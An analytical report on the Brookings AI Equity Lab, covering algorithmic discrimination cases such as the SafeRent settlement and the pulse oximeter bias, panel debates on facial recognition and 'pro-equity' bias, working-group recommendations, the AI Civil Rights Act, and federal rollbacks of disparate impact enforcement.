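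McDaniels said it "seemed like" an algorithm had rejected her. Nobody outside the company established that one had, and loanDepot denied that race played any part. The Markup's wider analysis is better evidence of a problem. It compared more than two million applications from 2019, holding 17 factors constant, and found lenders 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. The reporters had no access to credit scores, but the federal consumer finance bureau did, and it still found a gap after accounting for them. Both analyses cover lenders' final decisions. The government does not release the underwriting software's results, so neither analysis can show how much of the gap comes from an algorithm.

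The third case was the strongest. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher and references showing 16 years of on-time rent payments. A landlord's management company turned her down in 2021 because of a score from SafeRent Solutions and told her it did not accept appeals, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Her disparate impact suit alleged that the score ignored vouchers and relied too heavily on credit history, which hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular. Vouchers pay more than 73 percent of the rent on average, according to her lawyers at Cohen Milstein, so a score that leaves them out does not account for most of the rent.

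SafeRent argued that it was not responsible because landlords made the final decision. The judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders in certain cases and to have an outside party approved by the plaintiffs validate any new score. Turner Lee told the audience that it "was discovered" that the company had denied Black applicants by race and income, but no court found that. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from treating the settlement as an admission or as proof of the allegations. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement for five years, which is stronger enforcement than any voluntary audit offers.

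### Better facial recognition, or less of it

After the speech, Turner Lee moderated a panel. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, complained that facial recognition works poorly on people with skin like his. One response would be to train it on more Black faces, as Turner Lee and her co-authors had suggested in 2019.

Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty and had led the Lab's journalism group, warned against taking that for granted. She said more varied data might be right in health care, but a camera network that recognizes everyone equally well is also better for surveillance. She feared that people would lose the freedom to protest in the street without being identified. Hewitt said he agreed "100%".

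Turner Lee saw a difficulty for people who would prefer that a technology not improve. "Without agency, you're still subjected to it", she said, and they are then subjected to its errors as well. She had sat on a National Academies committee that struggled with the question. For her, the central issue was who has the power to decide where a system is used.

Hewitt argued for harm reduction. He accepted that there should be red lines, some clearer than others, but he did not expect structural racism to end in his lifetime and wanted to limit the damage in the meantime. He had joined a Homeland Security advisory board, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and the chief executive of Delta Air Lines, because he thought someone had to try to influence what it produced.

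Radsch replied that harm reduction takes the systems as given. A few very rich companies control the computing power, data and talent, and use their profits to influence the rules. Advocates on such boards, she said, are "tiny peons sitting next to these giant thrones". She wanted policy to intervene earlier and make room for companies with other business models, which might protect privacy and design for equity from the start.

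Woodruff's case suggests that accuracy is not enough. Even an accurate search cannot find someone whose picture is not in the database, and Levy noted that nobody knew whether the real suspect's picture was there. But harm reduction might well have prevented Woodruff's arrest. Detroit has since barred its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based on a facial recognition match and a line-up unless they have other reliable evidence. The city kept the software, however, and the rule does not reduce the companies' power. It also does not address Radsch's larger worry, because police can track a crowd without arresting anyone.

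Turner Lee defended the sector approach on practical grounds. She said Washington had spent four or five years aiming for perfect legislation and had produced no regulation. Insurers, lenders and school suppliers had begun using AI, so the issue no longer concerned only a few technology firms. People in health care and education wanted to know how existing rules applied to AI, without rewriting HIPAA, the medical privacy law, or reopening the civil rights statutes that covered education.

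The SafeRent settlement supports her argument, since you have to know how vouchers work to see what was wrong with the score. But guidance for a sector has little effect on how a product is developed before it reaches that sector. Radsch had pointed out that developers train general-purpose models heavily on news, mostly from large American outlets in big cities, and that health and education products are then built on those models. A hospital can test one of these products but can't change the data used to train the underlying model.

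### The objection to a "pro-equity" bias

Bob Wyman, an audience member, worried that correcting a model's learned bias means deliberately giving it a pro-equity bias, which Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump would define differently. Worse, he said, users would notice. When chatbots refused to answer questions about the candidates before the election, people realized that somebody unknown was deciding what they could learn. He said users can roughly guess the biases of a model trained on the web, but not after a committee has adjusted it.

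Radsch said that people should not have that much confidence in these systems. She conceded that corrections can go wrong, citing an image generator that had produced Black Nazis. But she argued that every source of information involves choices, even a library, and that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was deliberately built to be politically incorrect. She proposed that developers disclose their data and cite sources, and that users learn about the systems' slant.

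Turner Lee distinguished the treatment of candidates, which she regarded as a matter of speech, from well-documented inequalities in data. She thought developers should ask whether a sample leaves people out, as researchers have to. She said this "just makes sense" and did not consider it a pro-equity bias.

Her reply works well for a tool with a definite job. Correcting the health care algorithm from the 2020 panel, for example, would make it better at its task. The reply is weaker where accuracy does not settle what is fair, as in the COMPAS dispute, because some users will reject whichever measure of fairness the developer chooses. Wyman's objection largely stands for chatbots. Disclosure would show users who had adjusted a model and how, but some would trust the model less as a result. Radsch was willing to accept that, and lower trust may be healthier than misplaced trust, but it does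 not solve the problem Wyman raised.

### A seat at the table

Turner Lee had spoken repeatedly of bringing people to the table. The last questioner, a Howard University graduate named Tim, said that people who sit down in a restaurant expect to eat, and asked what justice people would get from being at the table.

Hewitt agreed that representation was insufficient. He had worked on policing for New York State, where people hoped hiring more Black and brown officers would help. But he had seen Black officers shoot Black people too. He still thought it mattered to have Black scientists and content creators in AI, because doing nothing would leave the decisions to others. Radsch added that technology companies ask activists around the world for advice without paying them. Turner Lee said there should be several seats at the table and that someone should cover the cost.

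The question also applies to the Lab, which can choose its guests and publish their recommendations but cannot make any company or agency act on them. Hewitt had said earlier that he prayed the Lab would produce ideas for regulation as well as innovation.

### The model bill and the AI Civil Rights Act

In December 2023 his own organization, the Lawyers' Committee, had published the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a model bill that legislators could adopt in whole or in part. Groups including the NAACP and the National Urban League endorsed it. Congress was considering AI legislation at the time, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had said in November that it was months away. *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act* (Miller, 2024) said it was still unclear by March 2024 what a broader law would look like.

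According to TheHub.news' *Lawyers’ Committee Debuts New Legislation Protecting Civil Rights*, the model bill would require audits before a system's release and impact assessments afterward. It would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to take steps to prevent harm from their products. Hewitt compared this to the rules for toasters, under which somebody has to pay if one burns down your house. This duty would make it harder for a company like SafeRent to blame the landlord.

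Another provision is data minimization, which limits the personal data a company may collect or keep. Hewitt saw it as a way to prevent misuse. It partly conflicts with the audits, which need data on race. The 2019 safe harbor proposal had addressed the same conflict. A law with both provisions needs an exception for testing.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024. Hewitt told the panel that it adopted most components of the model bill. It did not pass, and Markey reintroduced it with four other Democrats on December 2, 2025. House Democrats backed a companion bill. The new version would prohibit AI tools that discriminate, require independent audits and give legal protections to people those tools harm, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025). The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's oversight provisions,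 according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025). At the time, other members of Congress were discussing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

The Senate sent Markey's bill to its commerce committee on the day he introduced it. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative tracking page, showed no further action as of September 2026. The bill is still not law in December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

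## The working groups and their recommendations (2024 to 2026)

While the AI Civil Rights Act was pending in Congress, the AI Equity Lab's working groups wrote advice that hospitals, newsrooms and developers could follow without a new law. The health care group produced the longest report. *Health and AI* (Turner Lee, Simmons and Crawford, 2025) describes four online sessions that 14 experts held in September and October 2024, and makes seven recommendations. Michael Crawford of Howard University and Malaika Simmons, who works for a health research nonprofit, moderated the sessions.

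The physician Prateek Sharma was a member, as were an ethicist from Carnegie Mellon University, the head of a patient advocacy foundation, and staff of the drug company Takeda and the telehealth company ForHims. Renée Cummings, the Lab's co-founder, also took part. Nobody on the list was identified as a patient, and nobody on it worked for a federal regulator.

The group followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may share what was said but not who said it. This lets an employee criticize an industry without getting into trouble at work, but it also makes the remarks harder to judge. One expert said that "patient-centered" should be "a strategic imperative", and the meaning of that depends on whether the expert was a patient advocate or worked for a company that sells to patients.

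Turner Lee and her co-authors did not seek consensus, and they warn that some members may not have supported the findings. But they often write that the experts "agreed" or "found" something, so readers can't always tell how many people held a view.

### Seven recommendations and one faulty device

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Melanin interferes with the light, so the device can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. If a hospital gives extra oxygen when the reading falls below 92 percent, staff may withhold it from a patient whose true level is 90 but whose reading is 93.

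Turner Lee and colleagues present this as a fault of "AI-enabled" oximeters, although they also say researchers had documented the bias for decades. The cause is optical, but AI can spread the error because a program that uses the readings to prioritize patients for care will rank some of them too low. The Food and Drug Administration was revising its standards for the devices when the report came out.

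The report names who should carry out most of its recommendations but sets no numerical targets. The right-hand column below applies each recommendation to the oximeter and suggests a way to measure success.

| Recommendation | Who should act, according to the report | A possible use and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Make the necessary infrastructure accessible | Manufacturers and health providers, advised by diverse boards | Connect rural clinics to patients' home oximeters. Count the clinics that still can't receive readings. |
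| Teach patients and staff about AI | Manufacturers, providers, and federal and state agencies, with community groups | Warn health workers that a normal reading can be wrong. Check whether they still refer a breathless patient. |
| Represent patients throughout design and use | Organizations that develop AI | Try the device on people with a range of skin tones. Compare its errors with blood tests. |
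| Evaluate the data that trains health models | Nobody in particular | See how far a model's predictions change when blood tests replace oximeter readings. |
| Explain AI's benefits and limits | Governance boards, manufacturers and patient groups | Publish the error for each range of skin tones. Check whether hospitals use the figures when they buy. |
| Do more research on benefits and risks | Researchers and people who train clinicians | Find out how often the device misses dangerously low oxygen, and what happens to those patients. |
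| Set up governance for AI | Manufacturers and health organizations | Let a hospital board stop purchases. Measure the time from a warning to a replacement. |

Some of these recommendations depend on each other. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high for darker-skinned people and is right on average for everyone else. If 10 of 100 test subjects have darker skin, the average error is 0.3 points; if 30 do, it is 0.9. A manufacturer that only has to keep the average error below 1 point passes both times, so more representative testing exposes the fault only if someone reports the results by group. The report proposes public "governance scorecards" that could include these results, but it does not specify what the scorecards should contain.

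One of the group's recommendations was that developers be ready to pay community members for their expertise instead of expecting free advice. This answered a complaint raised at the Lab's December 2024 event. Payments would be easy to check, but they wouldn't show whether a developer acted on the advice.

The report ends with three questions for health organizations: who takes part, what data will train the model, and how the organization will govern it and tell its customers. The list is much shorter than the 2019 bias impact statement but has the same weakness, because no one has to publish the answers. The report acknowledges that many of the proposals depend on political will and funding.

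### What the sessions could establish

Four expert conversations can collect informed opinion and sometimes uncover problems that a developer would miss. The members listed groups that designers overlook, including children, older people and caregivers. They also pointed out that many small providers can't afford data storage and have to rely on outside firms, whose data often lacks local context.

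The sessions can't show how common a harm is. According to the report, minority health professionals have become increasingly doubtful about AI and reluctant to recommend it. That may well be true, but it would take a survey to establish. The report's firmer numbers come from outside the group, such as a federal estimate that 77 million people in the United States face a shortage of primary care providers.

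The sessions also cannot show whether a remedy works. The group thought that advisory boards and partnerships with community organizations could raise trust in AI. To find out, researchers would have to compare hospitals that tried these measures with similar ones that did not. Even then, trust would be a doubtful measure of success, because patients who trusted a faulty oximeter more would be worse off.

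### Whose news trains the models

The journalism group met in July 2024 and included news staff, librarians, academics, policymakers and technologists. *Journalism needs better representation to counter AI*, published by Brookings on December 23, 2024, describes their views. The participants liked AI for transcribing interviews and searching large datasets. They worried that it would make stories more alike, since a generative model tends toward the most likely output, and that newsrooms would come to depend on the companies selling them the technology. The article names Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among those companies and discloses that all four were general donors to Brookings.

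The article recommends fairer hiring and retention, more training, and shared standards for the use of AI. The case for hiring is that journalists from marginalized communities may notice stereotypes or culturally coded misinformation that get past a model. This is plausible, and an editor could test it by giving the same AI-written drafts to different teams and counting the errors they catch, but the article offers no such test. It cites a 2022 survey of laid-off journalists, in which 42 percent were people of color, compared with 17 percent of the workforce. If the survey is representative, it shows unequal layoffs, but it provides little evidence about AI, since ChatGPT only came out at the end of that year.

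The participants saw a training gap between organizations such as the Associated Press, which teach their staff to use AI, and small or minority-led newsrooms that can't afford to. A common style guide would cost little, but the article recommends hiring and training, which are harder to afford in an industry that laid off more than 500 people in January 2024 alone.

Old newspapers pose a harder problem. The *Afro*, a Black newspaper based in Baltimore, has preserved more than a million items, and Google partnered with it in 2011 to digitize its collections. Developers who train models on this archive without permission profit from work that an under-resourced publisher paid for, but if they leave it out, the models learn about Black history from other people's newspapers. The article recommends that developers credit and pay such publishers. Payment would solve the problem in principle,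 but a small publisher has little bargaining power against a large developer, and one archive makes up a tiny share of the training data. The participants suggested that diverse outlets form consortiums, which would at least give them more to bargain with.

### The sectors that produced work

The education group was the largest. The 70 people at its workshop included teachers, social service case managers and government staff, according to Brookings' transcript of Turner Lee's December 2024 speech. The Lab also held a public webinar on AI in education on July 25. The year was probably 2024, since Brookings called the Lab new at the time. The organizers hoped AI could personalize lessons but worried it would repeat older patterns of surveillance and profiling.

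Turner Lee expected the papers on journalism, health care and education within about two weeks of her speech. The journalism paper appeared on time and the health care paper in March. It is unclear whether the education paper ever came out. A different part of Brookings, the Center for Universal Education, published a large study of AI in schools in 2026. It concluded that the risks of generative AI to students currently overshadow the benefits, according to Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026).

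The record on the criminal justice group is inconsistent. In the same speech, Turner Lee introduced Damon Hewitt as a member of the group, but three months later the health report calls the criminal justice meeting "forthcoming" in a footnote. Perhaps the Lab had recruited the members but they had not yet held their main meeting. It is also unclear whether the group later published anything.

The Lab's original plan named six sectors. By March 2025, Turner Lee and colleagues listed health care, journalism, education, criminal justice and financial services. Employment, housing and voting were no longer on the list, though financial services could include mortgages. Of the six original sectors, only health care has a known working-group report. Employment and housing have none, even though federal discrimination law is most developed there and several of the Center's own examples, including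 Amazon's hiring tool and SafeRent's scores, came from those sectors.

### Safety for whom

Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings fellow, led the Lab's work on the "global majority", the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the West. Her series "AI safety and the global majority" brings in experts from these regions to counter what Brookings calls "Western-centric assumptions" about AI safety. In December 2024, Turner Lee said Okolo and her partners were also studying the language divide, sustainable development and the conditions of digital workers.

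The choice of whom to test a system on affects both its safety and whether it discriminates. If a developer checks a chatbot's medical advice only in English, the chatbot may be safe for English speakers but dangerous for Hausa speakers. That would be algorithmic bias by the 2019 definition. An average safety score could hide this bias, just as an average error hides the fault in an oximeter.

*Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluent Navajo speaker in the United States who tried ChatGPT and found that it mispronounced some words and confidently made up others. People trying to revive an endangered language could learn made-up words as if they were real.

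The Lab published their article on February 17, 2026, two months after one by Brooke Tanner, Josie Stewart and Turner Lee. It drew on a conference at Arizona State University in September 2025, not on a working group. Most of the 200 attendees came from or represented Tribal Nations, and 84 percent were already using AI in some way. Although the article warns that AI can make things up, the authors used transcripts that NotebookLM, an AI tool, had summarized.

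The health group had mostly wanted developers to collect better data on overlooked patients, but Gray and colleagues start from the harm that collecting data can do. Members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for a diabetes study and later learned that researchers had used it in unrelated genetic studies. The Tribe sued in 2004 and won a settlement. Their article therefore recommends that Tribes decide which data a model may use, write rules for outside companies, and consider keeping sensitive data on their own servers. Tribes could also negotiate jointly with AI companies.

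This gives the people affected more power than a seat on an advisory board does, because a Tribal Nation is a government and can refuse. But refusing has drawbacks. Private models and local servers cost more than public ones, and if a Tribe withholds recordings of its language, commercial chatbots will probably continue to produce poor output in it.

### The federal reversal

In December 2024, Turner Lee said she was uncertain how the next administration would value equity. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had directed federal agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing, public benefits and federal contractors' hiring. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. His order also called for AI systems free of ideological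 bias. Bob Wyman had raised a similar concern about "pro-equity" corrections at the Lab's event.

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The administration argues that the doctrine presumes discrimination from unequal results even when nobody intended any. It says employers then protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race, which is itself unequal treatment.

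New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and said it feared a disparate impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. An employer that adjusts a hiring algorithm's scores by race to reach the four-fifths ratio could also be found to have discriminated.

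Civil rights groups reply that the law does not forbid all unequal results. An employer may keep a test that is necessary for the job, unless it refuses a less harmful alternative that works as well. They also argue that intent is very hard to prove, and this argument is particularly strong for algorithms. Amazon's program marked down women's resumes, which could happen without anyone there wanting to hire fewer women. A rule against only intentional discrimination would probably not cover such a program unless the company knew about the fault and used the program because of it.

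Disparate impact law remained in force after the order, because a president can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Applicants and tenants can still sue. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. Private suits are a poor substitute for government investigations because, as Dariely Rodriguez pointed out in 2020, rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm screened them out.

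The change went further in criminal justice. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for police departments and other recipients of its grants. Private citizens had been unable to sue under those rules since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so only federal officials could enforce them.

It also affected the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that the health report used as a source of guidance. Turner Lee and her co-authors hoped NIST would build on its voluntary AI risk framework with more standards for finding and reducing bias. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

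### Whether the Lab changed its wording

In her December 2024 speech, Turner Lee urged the audience to keep using the word "equity" and said the coming papers were about equity in journalism, health care and education. The health report's subtitle refers to "responsible and ethical AI for all communities" rather than equity, but its text discusses health equity and racial disparities at length. Its recommendations can't be a response to the new administration, because the group finished meeting before the November 2024 election.

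The Lab's description of itself in Brookings' *Research and commentary* uses the phrase "inclusive, ethical, nondiscriminatory, and democratized" AI. The notice for the education webinar used the same four adjectives when the Lab was new, so they don't appear to mark a retreat from "equity". The Lab also kept its name. In a podcast that Brookings (2025) transcribed in August 2025, Turner Lee told listeners to look up the AI Equity Lab, and in March 2026 CHA's webinar announcement, *AI and Health Equity* (2026), introduced her as the Lab's creator.

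The Center's 2019 and 2021 papers recommended that Congress revisit the civil rights statutes, whereas its papers on health, journalism and Tribal Nations mostly recommend action by the organizations that build or use AI. The sector approach was already leading in this direction before the change of government. The February 2026 article mentions the administration's AI orders in one sentence, then counters them with the federal government's trust responsibility, an enforceable legal obligation to act in Tribal Nations' interest. Gray and colleagues argue that this responsibility requires the government to respect Tribes' own rules on AI.

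The Lab's founder has also moved closer to the civil rights organizations that were missing from the first roundtables. She endorsed an NAACP white paper on AI in medicine. The NAACP's *Building a Healthier Future* (2026) summarizes the paper's proposals, which include a governance framework based on transparency, fairness and community participation.

Brookings and the NAACP then scheduled a joint public discussion for December 2, 2026, on how AI is changing patient care. A paper accompanied the discussion, and both were titled *Can AI build more shared power and trust in health for Black communities?* (Brookings, 2026). On the same day, Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation* listed a new publication, apparently this paper, by Josie Stewart, Turner Lee, Chris Pernell of the NAACP and others. Turner Lee also discussed the subject with two physicians on Howard University's radio station,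 as Fisher (2026) announced on December 4 in *Health Care, AI and the Black Community*.

A month earlier, the NAACP and the drug company Sanofi had warned that a lack of nearby care, poor broadband and distrust could keep Black Americans from benefiting from medical AI, according to BlackPressUSA's *New NAACP Report Warns AI Could Deepen Health Disparities in Black Communities* (2026). The Lab's health group had identified the same three obstacles in 2024. Removing them would help people get AI tools that work, but would also put more faulty oximeters in their homes unless manufacturers fix the devices first.
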